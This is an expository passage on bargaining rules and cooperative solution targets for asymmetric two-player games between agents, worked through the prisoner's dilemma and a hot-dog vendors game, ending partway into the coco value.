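# Cooperative solution targets for asymmetric two-player games between AI agents

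## Why does asymmetry make cooperation hard to define?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. A two-player game has two agents, each with a set of possible actions. Every combination of their actions gives each agent a *payoff*, a number that measures how much that agent values the result. The agents may be people, companies, or AI systems that buy, sell and negotiate on somebody's behalf. A game is *symmetric* if swapping the two agents changes nothing, and *asymmetric* otherwise.

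Two agents who want to cooperate need a *solution target*, which is the pair of payoffs they aim for together with the joint plan that yields it. The target is usually obvious in a symmetric game, but an asymmetric game may have many plans that are free of waste, some better for one agent and some for the other. Cooperative game theory, which studies agents who can make agreements, has several competing rules for choosing among these plans.

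### The prisoner's dilemma and a skewed version

In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The table gives payoffs for a symmetric version and a skewed one, with Agent 1's payoff first.

| Agent 1's action, Agent 2's action | Symmetric | Skewed |
|---|---|---|
| C, C | 10, 10 | 2, 18 |
| C, D | 0, 12 | 0, 12 |
| D, C | 12, 0 | 12, 0 |
| D, D | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

In the symmetric version, if Agent 2 cooperates, Agent 1 gets 12 by defecting and 10 by cooperating. If Agent 2 defects, Agent 1 gets 4 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so it is Agent 1's *dominant* action, and by the same reasoning it is Agent 2's. Both therefore defect and get 4, although both could have gotten 10 by cooperating.

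Nobody disputes what cooperation would mean here, even though mutual cooperation is not the only efficient plan. The agents could toss a coin between mutual cooperation and a round in which Agent 1 defects alone. This gives them 11 and 5 on average, and no other plan gives one agent more without giving the other less. Agent 1 would prefer this plan, but every argument for (11, 5) is equally an argument for (5, 11). In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) formally required the solution to give both agents the same amount when the set of available payoff pairs is symmetric. The best equal pair is (10, 10). Douglas Hofstadter's argument for "superrational" cooperation also relies on the game's symmetry. Two agents who recognise that they reason identically can expect to make the same choice, and they do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

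In a symmetric game, symmetry determines the cooperative payoffs, though not always the actions that produce them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), mutual cooperation in a symmetric dilemma is efficient only if it pays each agent at least the average of what a lone defector and a lone cooperator get. If a lone defector got 24 instead of 12 and a lone cooperator got 0, the agents would do better by tossing a coin over who defects, for an average of 12 each, than by both cooperating.

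*What should superrational players do in asymmetric games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a skewed version of the dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays Agent 1 2 and Agent 2 18, while mutual defection still pays 4 each. The total from mutual cooperation is 20, as before. But Agent 1 gets less from it than from mutual defection, so it has no reason to want the outcome we previously called cooperation. Defecting is still dominant for Agent 1. Agent 2 would rather cooperate if Agent 1 did, but it can foresee that Agent 1 will defect, so it defects too.

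The post describes mutual defection as efficient in this game, which is true only if the agents must settle on one of the four cells. One commenter pointed out that if the first agent cooperates 45% of the time and the second 70% of the time, their average payoffs are 5.91 and 7.95. Using a shared coin toss to choose between (2, 18) and (12, 0) gives both agents more, with averages of 7 and 9. Other odds give other pairs of averages, which the two agents rank in opposite orders. Symmetry can't settle which pair to choose, because swapping the agents produces a different game.

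A milder skew in the payoffs would have left the dilemma intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument for mutual defection depends only on how each agent's own payoffs are ordered, not on comparisons between agents. If mutual cooperation gave 8 to Agent 1 and 11 to Agent 2, both would still prefer it to mutual defection. But Agent 1 could ask to defect alone a quarter of the time, which would give it an average of 9 and Agent 2 an average of 8.25. That plan is also Pareto efficient, and because the game is asymmetric, Agent 2 cannot object that it has an equal claim to the same arrangement.

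### The vendors game

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes an asymmetric game between two hot-dog sellers, Agent 1 and Agent 2. Each chooses between the airport (A), with 40 customers a day, and the beach (B), with 100. If they choose different places, each serves everyone there. If they choose the same place, they split the customers equally. Agent 1 earns $1 per item sold and Agent 2 earns $2. Agent 1 chooses the row and Agent 2 chooses the column.

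| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

AB denotes the cell in which Agent 1 is at the airport and Agent 2 is at the beach, and the other cells are named the same way. Going to the beach is the dominant strategy for both agents. Agent 1 gets 100 there instead of 20 if Agent 2 is at the airport, and 50 instead of 40 if Agent 2 is at the beach. Agent 2 gets 200 there instead of 40 if Agent 1 is at the airport, and 100 instead of 80 if Agent 1 is at the beach. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, and Agent 1 earns 50 while Agent 2 earns 100.

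These are also the agents' *maximin payoffs*, the most each can guarantee itself whatever the other does. At the beach, Agent 1 earns at least 50 and Agent 2 at least 100. At the airport, they might earn only 20 and 40, respectively.

When both sellers choose the beach, the airport goes unserved and they earn only $150 in total. The largest total is $240, at AB, where Agent 1 goes to the airport and the seller with the higher margin has the larger crowd. But Agent 1 earns only $40 at AB, $10 less than with no agreement. Sending Agent 2 to the airport instead makes a total of $180, but Agent 2 then earns $80 instead of $100. Unlike the symmetric prisoner's dilemma, this game has no cell that is better for both agents than the result of dominant play. Agent 1 should refuse the plan that makes the most money as it stands, and this conflict between the size of the total and its division is the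 central difficulty of asymmetric cooperation.

The pattern does not depend on these numbers. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses margins of $3 and $1 and crowds of 80 and 200. Dominant play then earns the two sellers $400 out of a possible $680, and the seller who would have to go to the airport would again earn less by going.

### The vocabulary, on this table

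An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no available plan makes one agent better off without making the other worse off. If the agents can choose only among the four cells, AB, BA and BB are all efficient. BB is no longer efficient if they can also use a joint lottery. A lottery that picks AB with probability 2/3 and BA with probability 1/3 gives them (60, 160) on average, and reversing the odds gives (80, 120). Both lotteries give each agent more than the (50, 100) from BB. Across lotteries between AB and BA, each extra dollar for Agent 1 costs Agent 2 two dollars.

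The *disagreement point* is the pair of payoffs that the agents get if they reach no agreement. On the simplest reading, it is (50, 100) here. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives each agent at least its payoff at that point. Neither AB nor BA is individually rational, but a lottery between them is if it gives BA a probability between one sixth and five sixths. The expected payoffs of the efficient, individually rational lotteries therefore range from (50, 180), where Agent 2 gets the whole gain over the disagreement point, to (90, 100), where Agent 1 gets it.

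A *side payment* is a transfer of money or another valued resource from one agent to the other, outside the moves of the game. A side payment can make AB acceptable to both agents. If Agent 2 pays Agent 1 $30 a day for staying at the airport, they end with (70, 170). Any payment between $10 and $100 leaves neither of them worse off than at BB. Side payments therefore let the agents earn the full $240, but they still need a way to divide it. The coco value is one rule for setting the payment.

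All of this assumes a *binding agreement*, one that neither agent can break. Suppose Agent 2 has paid its $30 and gone to the beach. Agent 1 now earns 40 from customers at the airport but could earn 50 at the beach, so it has a reason to keep the money and move there. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, used the word "cooperative" for situations in which two individuals can discuss a joint plan and enforce the agreement they reach. Enforcement may come from a contract, from software, or from repeated play. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games*, complained that theorists almost never defined "agreement" in terms of the operations by which players reach and record one.

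A *utility scale* is the unit in which an agent's payoffs measure its preferences. The choice of unit is partly arbitrary because, as Nash pointed out, multiplying an agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, describes the same preferences. If we record Agent 2's payoffs in tens of dollars, AB becomes (40, 20) and BA becomes (100, 8). The largest sum is now at BA, although neither agent's preferences have changed. "Maximise the total" is therefore meaningful only when the two scales share a unit. Dollars are a shared unit in the vendors game, provided that each seller values a gamble at its average dollar return and that a dollar counts equally for both.

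### Other ways in which two agents can differ

The vendors' payoffs differ because their profit margins differ. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, which discusses cooperation between agents who reason alike, notes that the standard prisoner's dilemma gives both players the same information and payoffs, whereas real agents who might cooperate also differ in goals, biases and resources. Some of these differences affect which divisions are possible, and others affect which of them an agent can hold out for.

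Agents may have different actions available. In Kalai and Kalai's Sacrifice game, one agent can decline, which gives both nothing, or sacrifice, which costs it $1 and gives the other $3. The other agent has no move. *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden's essay on cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, gives an example in which Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any sum to Alice. Alice has only one way to cooperate, but "cooperate" does not specify how much Bob should send.

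The agents may have different information. Kalai and Kalai also describe a version of the vendors game in which sunny and cloudy days are equally likely, and the beach draws 200 customers on a sunny day and none on a cloudy one. Agent 1 knows the weather and Agent 2 does not. The agents would earn the most by pooling what they know, but Agent 1 may have reasons to misreport the weather.

Patience matters when talks take time or the game repeats. A *discount factor* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on the next round's payoff relative to this round's. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values $100 next round at $90 now, while an agent with a factor of 0.5 values it at $50 and so gives up more by waiting for a better offer. Schelling noted that, unless both players discount time at a constant rate, delay changes the game, and a player can change it simply by failing to agree.

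An agent's power to harm the other is separate from its earning power. Starting from AB, Agent 1 can move its cart to the beach, which costs Agent 2 $100 a day and gains Agent 1 $10. In other games, the harmful action also hurts the agent that takes it. An agent that can commit in advance to a harmful action if talks fail has a *variable threat*, and the disagreement point then depends on the threats the two agents choose.

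Finally, one agent may be the better negotiator. Nash ruled this out by assuming equal bargaining skill. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), each side chooses how tough to be, and more toughness raises the risk that talks break down. Identical bargainers split the gain evenly, the more risk-averse of two bargainers gets less, and a parameter for bargaining strength can shift the split further. Whether a solution target should reward bargaining skill is debatable. Kalai and Kalai consider the influence of skill a reason to prefer a neutral arbiter, who can look for an equitable outcome based only on the strategic facts.

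### What a solution target has to do

Nash described a solution as determining how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each individual. Kalai and Kalai want an arbitrator's outcomes to be "efficient, fair, stable and easy to compute". For two agents who must act on the solution, these ideas translate into practical demands that simple rules don't meet, even in the vendors game.

The target must exist. A rule that gave each agent the payoff from its best individually rational lottery would require $90 for Agent 1 and $180 for Agent 2, and no plan without side payments yields both. The target must also be unique, or nearly so. The rule "Choose something efficient that both prefer to BB" leaves a whole line of lotteries for the agents to disagree over. Finally, the agents must be able to compute the target. This is easy with four cells, but Kalai and Kalai point out that for chess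 even the *minimax value*, the payoff that best play by both sides yields in a game of pure conflict, is computationally infeasible.

Both sides must also be able to accept the cooperative target. Agent 2 earns $100 with no agreement, so it would turn down the efficient lottery that gives each seller $93.33, even though equal payoffs sound fair.

The central concept of non-cooperative game theory, the *Nash equilibrium*, does not give us all this. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent gains by departing alone. The vendors game, played once, has exactly one, BB, which is the wasteful outcome the agents wanted to escape. If the agents can make commitments, better equilibria appear, but there are far too many of them.

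Program games show how this happens. Each side submits a computer program that can read the other side's program before it acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) suggests these games as a model of principals who design AI agents. Suppose both sellers submit a program that carries out the lottery worth (60, 160) if the other program is identical, and otherwise goes to the beach. This pair of programs is an equilibrium. If Agent 2 submitted anything else, it would face Agent 1 at the beach and earn at most 100 instead of 160. If Agent 1 did so, it would fall from 60 to at most 50. But the same argument holds if both programs specify (80, 120), (50, 180) or the original (50, 100) instead.

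Moshe Tennenholtz proved a general result of this kind in 2004. As *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* states it, program equilibria can achieve any feasible, individually rational payoffs. If the vendors' programs share a random device, these payoffs include every point in the triangle with corners (50, 100), (50, 180) and (90, 100).

Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*, and similar ones hold for repeated games. *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) identifies a weakness in these theorems, which is that they don't specify which point to select. Kalai and Kalai conclude that game theory has to go further and recommend one equilibrium as a focal point. The two sellers need such a recommendation. If Agent 1 submits the program for (80, 120) and Agent 2 submits the one for (60, 160), neither program finds the text it expects, so each sends its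 cart to the beach.

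## What do the standard bargaining rules choose when no payment is possible?

If the two sellers cannot pay each other, they can bargain only over which lottery between AB and BA to use. The average payoffs from these lotteries lie on the line u2 = 280 − 2·u1, where u1 is Agent 1's payoff and u2 is Agent 2's. This line of efficient outcomes is the *frontier*. On its individually rational part, between (50, 180) and (90, 100), Agent 1 can gain at most $40 over disagreement and Agent 2 at most $80.

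A bargaining rule takes the available payoff pairs and the disagreement point (d1, d2), and selects one pair or sometimes several. Theorists usually defend a rule by stating *axioms*, general conditions that an acceptable rule should satisfy, and proving that no other rule satisfies them all. The disagreement point is (50, 100) throughout this section.

### Four rules and their answers

The *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash proposed in 1950, maximises the product of the two gains, (u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2). On the vendors' frontier this product is (u1 − 50) × (180 − 2·u1), which equals 2 × (u1 − 50) × (90 − u1). It is zero at u1 = 50 and u1 = 90 and largest halfway between them, at u1 = 70, where agent 2 gets 140. The vendors can achieve (70, 140) by tossing a fair coin between AB and BA each morning, or by taking turns at the beach.

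Nash derived the product from four axioms. The first two are efficiency and equal treatment in symmetric problems. The third, *scale invariance*, requires that changing the unit or zero point of one agent's utility leave the agreed plan unchanged. The fourth, *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA), requires that the solution stay the same when other plans become unavailable, as long as the disagreement point is unchanged.

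The first three axioms alone settle the vendors game. Counting customers instead of dollars halves Agent 2's payoffs and leaves Agent 1's unchanged, so AB becomes (40, 100), BA becomes (100, 40) and BB becomes (50, 50). The game is now symmetric, and the best equal outcome is 70 customers each, which is (70, 140) in dollars. Any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule that returns a single answer must therefore choose (70, 140). Such a rule gives no weight to Agent 2 earning twice as much per customer.

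In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to Nash's rule. The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gains. If m1 and m2 are the most each agent could get from an individually rational plan, the solution is the efficient point at which (u1 − d1)/(m1 − d1) = (u2 − d2)/(m2 − d2). For the vendors, a common fraction t gives payoffs of 50 + 40t and 100 + 80t. On the frontier, 100 + 80t = 180 − 80t, so t is one half and the result is again (70, 140). Kalai and Smorodinsky kept Nash's first three axioms and replaced IIA with *monotonicity*, which requires that if new plans become available and the most one agent could get stays the same, the other agent does not end up with less.

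The *egalitarian solution*, which Kalai characterised in 1977, gives both agents equal gains, so u1 − d1 = u2 − d2. If each agent gains g, then 100 + g = 280 − 2 × (50 + g), so g is about 26.7. The outcome is (76.7, 126.7), which the sellers reach by playing AB about 39% of the time. Kalai's axioms include symmetry and a stronger form of monotonicity, under which new plans must never hurt either agent. They require efficiency only in the weak sense that no other plan makes both agents better off. For example, if Agent 1 could gain at most $20 and Agent 2 could gain $40 without reducing Agent 1's gain, equal gains would give Agent 2 $20 less than it could have had. A common remedy is to maximise the smaller gain, and then the larger one if there is a tie.

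The *utilitarian solution* maximises u1 + u2. On the vendors' frontier this sum is 280 − u1, so the rule minimises Agent 1's payoff and chooses AB, at (40, 200). Agent 1 would refuse this. If the solution must also be individually rational, the rule chooses (50, 180), which gives Agent 2 the entire gain. Maximising total utility is a much older idea than bargaining theory. John Harsanyi gave it an influential axiomatic defence in 1955, and Roger Myerson characterised it as a bargaining solution in 1981.

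### Changing one agent's scale

The table compares the four rules when we record Agent 2's payoffs in tens of dollars instead of dollars. The last column converts the results back into dollars. For the utilitarian rule, we consider only individually rational outcomes.

| Rule | Both agents in dollars | Agent 2 in tens of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 70, 140 | 70, 140 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 70, 140 | 70, 140 |
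| Egalitarian | 76.7, 126.7 | 56.7, 166.7 |
| Utilitarian | 50, 180 | 90, 100 |

The Nash product is divided by ten, so the same plan maximises it, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky fractions do not change. But one unit of gain for Agent 2 is now worth $10, so if both agents gain the same number of units, Agent 2 gains ten times as many dollars as Agent 1. The utilitarian solution moves to the opposite end of the frontier. If we count customers instead, every plan on the frontier has a total of 140, so the utilitarian rule cannot choose among them.

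Whether this sensitivity is a defect depends on what the numbers mean. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) considers two agents who value an indivisible item at $100 and $50. If these figures are what each would pay, it seems reasonable to give the item to the first agent, but a scale-invariant rule must treat the case as if both valued it at $50. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions can use the difference in value, which the other two ignore, if both agents accept the common unit. Two AI agents whose utility functions came from separate designers may have no such unit.

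### The dispute over irrelevant alternatives

Suppose the city lets Agent 1 have the beach to itself on at most half of all days. The coin toss between AB and BA is still allowed, so the Nash solution remains (70, 140). But the most Agent 1 can earn while Agent 2 earns at least $100 falls from $90 to $74. Agent 1 would earn $74 by having the beach alone on half of the days, going to the airport alone on a tenth, and sharing the beach on the rest. Its largest possible gain is therefore $24 instead of $40. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to (65, 150), where each seller gets five eighths of its largest possible gain.

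A supporter of IIA would say that the sellers had already rejected the plans the city has banned, so the ban should make no difference. A critic would reply that those plans were evidence of how much Agent 1 could reasonably ask for. Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, notes that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa criticised the axiom in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*.

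The critics can also point to cases in which Nash's rule makes an agent worse off because the available plans have improved. Suppose two agents can get (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any lottery over these, and both get nothing if they disagree. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky both choose (75, 75). Now add a plan worth (100, 70). For any positive payoff to Agent 1, the most Agent 2 can get has risen, and each agent's maximum is still 100. The Nash solution nonetheless moves to (100, 70), and Agent 2 loses 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (76.9, 76.9).

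However, Kalai-Smorodinsky has a similar problem. If the city lifts its restriction on the beach, Agent 2's payoff falls from $150 to $140, even though every earlier option is still available. Only the egalitarian solution ensures that neither agent ever loses when options are added. It gives (71.8, 121.8) under the restriction and (76.7, 126.7) without it, but its choice depends on the utility scales.

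Some theorists have looked for a middle position by modifying IIA. Peitler uses a weaker version that applies only when removing plans leaves each agent's best possible payoff unchanged. Both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules satisfy this version, but it does not apply to the beach restriction, which lowers Agent 1's best payoff. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) also modifies IIA and arrives at a family of rules. These select a broader set of outcomes than Nash's rule does, which is a disadvantage for two agents who need to settle on one plan.

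### Where Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky part

The two rules can also disagree in an ordinary division problem. Suppose two agents must split one unit of a good and get nothing if they fail to agree. Agent 1 is risk-neutral, so its utility from a share x is x. Agent 2's utility is the square root of its share, √(1 − x), so it is risk-averse and would rather have half the good for certain than a coin toss for all of it.

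The Nash solution maximises x × √(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2 × (1 − x) = x, so Agent 1 gets 2/3 of the good and Agent 2 gets 1/3. Their utilities are 0.667 and 0.577. Each agent's largest possible utility is 1, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires x = √(1 − x), or x² + x − 1 = 0. Both agents then get a utility of 0.618, with Agent 1 receiving 61.8% of the good and Agent 2 receiving 38.2%. Both solutions give Agent 2, which is risk-averse, less than half of the good, and the Nash solution gives it the smaller share.

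This example shows how Nash's proof uses IIA. On a graph of the utility pairs, the straight line that touches the frontier at the Nash solution meets the axes at a utility of 1.333 for Agent 1 and 1.155 for Agent 2, and the Nash solution is the midpoint between those two points. If the agents could reach every point in the triangle under this line, we could rescale their utilities to make the problem symmetric, as we did by counting customers, and the first three axioms would select the midpoint. The real set of utility pairs lies inside this triangle and contains the midpoint, so by IIA the midpoint is also the solution to the real problem. A critic can object that neither agent could have had a utility above 1, so what they get should not depend on the larger triangle.

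On the scales used here, the egalitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give Agent 1 61.8% of the good, and the utilitarian solution gives it 75%. Doubling Agent 2's utility scale raises Agent 1's share to about 83% under the egalitarian solution and cuts it to zero under the utilitarian solution. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions do not change.

### How much does the choice of rule matter?

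Steinerberger looked for the greatest possible distance on a graph between the solutions that two rules choose. He measured each agent's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain so that different problems could be compared. The greatest distance between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions is √5/6, or about 0.37. In the square-root example, the distance is only about 0.06.

Nash's rule and Kalai-Smorodinsky differ most when Agent 2 can have its full gain while Agent 1 still gets half of its own, but Agent 1 can have its full gain only if Agent 2 gets nothing. Nash's rule then gives Agent 1 half of its full gain and Agent 2 all of its own, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each agent two-thirds. Steinerberger suggests that Kalai-Smorodinsky ignores Agent 2's advantage in this case and that Nash perhaps overemphasises it. He also cites some experimental evidence that people prefer something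 closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

*Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (Shedlezki and Agmon, 2026) compared all four rules by simulation. In its model, two agents travel across a network from different starting points to different destinations, and each wants to arrive as early as possible. At some nodes, the delay is shorter if the agents go through together. To do this, one agent may have to wait for the other or take a detour, and either may prefer to leave the partnership early.

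Shedlezki and Agmon proved that a Nash equilibrium in fixed routes always exists, and that the agents in a cooperative equilibrium travel together for a single continuous stretch. When there are several equilibria and none is better for both agents than another, the agents have to choose between them. The study treated this choice as a bargaining problem over lotteries between equilibria. An agent's payoff was the time it saved compared with its quickest solo route, and the disagreement point was both agents traveling alone. Payoffs were measured in time, so the egalitarian and utilitarian rules had a common scale.

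The simulations used grid maps from a standard benchmark for path planning. In one setting, 70% of nodes offered savings, and a lone agent took about ten times as long at these nodes as a pair. Among the maps with more than one equilibrium, the agents' average travel time was 39% to 40% of the solo time under every rule. Combined travel time differed somewhat more between rules. The combined time exceeded the lowest possible total by 1.6% under the utilitarian rule, about the same under Nash, 3.5% under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 4.0% under the egalitarian rule. The worst equilibrium exceeded it by 11%. On the shortest routes, the excess ranged from 3.1% under the utilitarian rule to 10.4% under the egalitarian rule.

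Shedlezki and Agmon conclude that agents can adopt a social objective, such as the lowest total time, without giving up much individually. Their averages over many maps reasonably support this, but show little about who gains on any one map. The agents also had few equilibria to choose from, averaging fewer than two per map in the setting above. In the vendors game, where the whole frontier is open to negotiation, moving from the egalitarian to the individually rational utilitarian solution costs Agent 1 its entire gain of $26.70.

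### Relative utilitarianism and the problem of ties

*Relative utilitarianism* is meant to keep the utilitarian idea without depending on arbitrary scales. It rescales each agent's gains to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at the agent's best individually rational outcome, then maximises the sum. In the vendors game, the sum is (u1 − 50)/40 + (u2 − 100)/80. On the frontier, the second term equals (90 − u1)/40, so the total is 40/40 = 1 whatever u1 is. Every plan from (50, 180) to (90, 100) is therefore optimal, and the rule does not help the sellers choose among them.

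The tie occurs whenever the individually rational frontier is a single straight line from one agent's disagreement payoff to the other's. The simplest example is splitting a dollar between two risk-neutral agents. A curved frontier usually gives a single answer, such as 3/4 for the risk-neutral agent in the square-root example. A bend in the frontier can also give a single answer. For example, under the city's restriction on the beach, relative utilitarianism selects only (70, 140).

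Even when relative utilitarianism selects a single plan, its choice can be unstable. Suppose the sellers find a plan worth (90, 101), which improves one end of the frontier by $1. Relative utilitarianism now selects that plan, which gives Agent 1 its full $40 gain and Agent 2 a gain of $1. An extra dollar for Agent 1 at the other end would have had the opposite effect. Under the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, each seller's payoff changes by less than 30 cents. Steinerberger uses a similar example to show that relative utilitarianism can be as far as 0.71 from either solution on his measure.

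Peitler nevertheless argues that relative utilitarianism is the right rule for a rational arbitrator. Suppose the arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two agents. Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky both choose a coin toss over giving the item to either agent outright. But under the standard theory of rational choice, a lottery is worth the average of its possible results, so an arbitrator who strictly prefers the coin toss to both results violates the theory.

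Peitler states this idea as two axioms. The first, "no benefit of randomization", requires that any plan chosen when lotteries are impossible must still be chosen when they become possible. The second requires that if two plans are both chosen, every available lottery between them is chosen too. Together with efficiency, scale invariance, the weaker form of IIA, and a form of symmetry that allows several answers, these axioms imply relative utilitarianism.

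To prove this for two agents, rescale the gains so that each agent's maximum is 1, and suppose the only efficient plans are (1, x) and (x, 1). Symmetry and efficiency require the rule to choose both. Once lotteries are possible, the two new axioms require it to choose every point on the line between them, where the gains add up to 1 + x. Any other problem in which the largest sum is 1 + x fits under this line and touches it somewhere. By the weaker IIA, the rule then chooses the points where it touches, which are exactly the points with the largest sum.

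One objection is that a coin toss gives both agents a fair chance. Peitler replies that if people value an open and equal procedure for its own sake, their payoffs should include that value. A coin can also break a tie or restrain a biased arbitrator, but neither use makes the lottery better than its results. He imagines a device that destroys the item with some probability and otherwise tosses a fair coin. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules would both select this device even if it destroyed the item 99% of the time. This is an effective argument against accepting a large loss for equal chances. In the vendors game, though, a lottery wastes nothing, and the sellers still need to know which lottery to use.

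The tie also causes a problem in the negotiation procedure that Peitler designed for this rule. Each agent proposes a plan and states how good it is for each agent, on the scale from 0 to 1. If both make the same proposal, it takes effect. If their proposals differ, they test the one with the higher claimed total, and an agent who thinks the claims are inflated can reject it. But if the claimed totals are equal, the agents get the disagreement outcome. Suppose Agent 1 proposes the lottery worth (80, 120) and Agent 2 proposes the one worth (60, 160). Both plans are optimal and have a true total of 1, so if both agents report honestly, they get the disagreement outcome, with both sellers at the beach.

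### Weights and patience

A *weighted Nash solution* drops the requirement of symmetry and maximises (u1 − d1)^w × (u2 − d2)^(1 − w), where w, between 0 and 1, represents Agent 1's bargaining power. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed this version in 1972. In the vendors game it gives Agent 1 a fraction w of its largest gain, so the outcome is (50 + 40w, 180 − 80w). A weight of 1/2 gives the ordinary Nash solution, and a weight of 3/4 gives (80, 120). Relative utilitarianism can also have weights, but in this game unequal weights would give the whole gain to the agent with the larger weight.

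The formula takes the weight as given. One possible source is patience, as Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 with a model of *alternating offers*. Two agents want to split one unit, and Agent 1 proposes a division. If Agent 2 rejects it, a round passes and Agent 2 makes the next proposal. They keep alternating until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. For each round of delay, Agent 1 discounts its share by a factor δ1 and Agent 2 by a factor δ2.

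Let x be the share that Agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share that Agent 2 keeps when it proposes. Agent 2 will accept an offer that is worth at least as much as waiting a round to get y, and Agent 1 has no reason to offer more. So 1 − x = δ2·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ1·x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1·δ2).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division that can result if each agent's strategy must be a best reply after every possible sequence of offers. The agents also agree immediately, because both can foresee the result of delay.

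The vendors' fractions of their largest gains add up to 1 on the frontier, so they too are splitting one unit. They keep earning their BB payoffs while they bargain, so only the gains are delayed. Suppose Agent 1's discount factor is 0.9 and Agent 2's is 0.5. If Agent 1 makes the first offer, it gets 0.5/0.55, or 91%, of its largest gain, and the outcome is about (86.4, 107.3). If Agent 2 makes the first offer, Agent 1 still gets 82%, and the outcome is about (82.7, 114.5).

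The advantage of going first shrinks as offers come faster. If the sellers can make offers ten times as fast, and are as impatient per hour as before, Agent 1 gets 87.3% when it goes first and 86.3% when it goes second. As the time between offers approaches zero, the order stops mattering and Agent 1's share approaches ln δ2 / (ln δ1 + ln δ2), or 86.8%. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that this limit is a weighted Nash solution, with that share as Agent 1's weight, even when the frontier is curved. For the vendors, the solution is about (84.7, 110.6). When both agents are equally patient, the limit is the ordinary Nash solution.

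This justifies the Nash product without relying on IIA, but not in the way the axioms do. Rubinstein's model predicts what self-interested agents will agree to when delay makes an agreement worth less to them and each knows how impatient the other is. It does not show that the patient agent deserves more. An arbitrator who can impose a plan at once has no delay to account for, and would need another reason to give Agent 1 86.8% of its largest gain instead of half.

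## How do side payments single out one division?

Without side payments, the sellers' choice of a lottery settled both their total earnings and how they were divided. Side payments separate these two decisions. Suppose that a payment lowers the payer's utility by exactly as much as it raises the receiver's, a condition known as *transferable utility*. From AB, where the sellers earn (40, 200), payments can produce any pair of payoffs that adds up to $240. From BA, they can produce only pairs that add up to $180, and from BB only pairs that add up to $150.

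Both sellers can improve on any agreement with a lower total by playing AB with a suitable side payment. For example, tossing a fair coin between AB and BA gave them (70, 140), a total of $210. If they play AB every day and Agent 2 pays Agent 1 $45, they get (85, 155), which is $15 more for each. Agents who can pay each other therefore have no reason to disagree about which actions to take, only about the size of the payment.

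The frontier is now the straight line u1 + u2 = 240, on which an extra dollar for Agent 1 costs Agent 2 one dollar instead of two. If the disagreement point is still (50, 100), the sellers have a surplus of $90 to divide. The Nash product is (u1 − 50) × (140 − u1), which is largest at u1 = 95. The egalitarian solution gives each seller a gain of $45, and so does Kalai-Smorodinsky, because both sellers have the same maximum gain of $90. All three rules therefore select (95, 145), and Agent 2 pays $55. The utilitarian rule also selects AB, but it doesn't determine the payment, because the total is $240 whatever Agent 2 pays.

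This agreement arises because, once we subtract the disagreement payoffs, the possible gains are all the pairs that add up to $90 or less, and swapping the agents leaves this set unchanged. Efficiency and equal treatment then require equal gains. If s is the largest total payoff and (d1, d2) is the disagreement point, Agent 1 gets d1 + (s − d1 − d2)/2 and Agent 2 gets d2 + (s − d1 − d2)/2.

### Where the disagreement point comes from

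We can rewrite these payoffs as s/2 + (d1 − d2)/2 for Agent 1 and s/2 − (d1 − d2)/2 for Agent 2. The disagreement point therefore affects the division only through Agent 1's *lead*, d1 − d2. For example, if both agents' disagreement payoffs fell by $20, the division would stay the same.

In Nash's 1953 model, the agents choose variable threats before they bargain, and these threats determine the disagreement point. Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain in *Cooperative strategic games* that, when utility is transferable, Agent 1 wants its lead at the disagreement point to be as large as possible and Agent 2 wants it as small as possible. Choosing threats is therefore a zero-sum game. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, this game has exactly one value, δ, so the agents end with (s + δ)/2 and (s − δ)/2.

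In the vendors game, Agent 1's lead is −20 at AA, −160 at AB, 20 at BA and −50 at BB. The beach is the better threat for each seller whatever the other does, so δ is −50 and the outcome is again (95, 145). The best threats here are also the dominant actions, so the simple disagreement point gave the right answer. In other games, an agent's best threat may be an action it would never otherwise take.

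### The coco value

Kalai and Kalai reach the same division by splitting the game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. Let A be the table of Agent 1's payoffs and B the table of Agent 2's. In every cell,

(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

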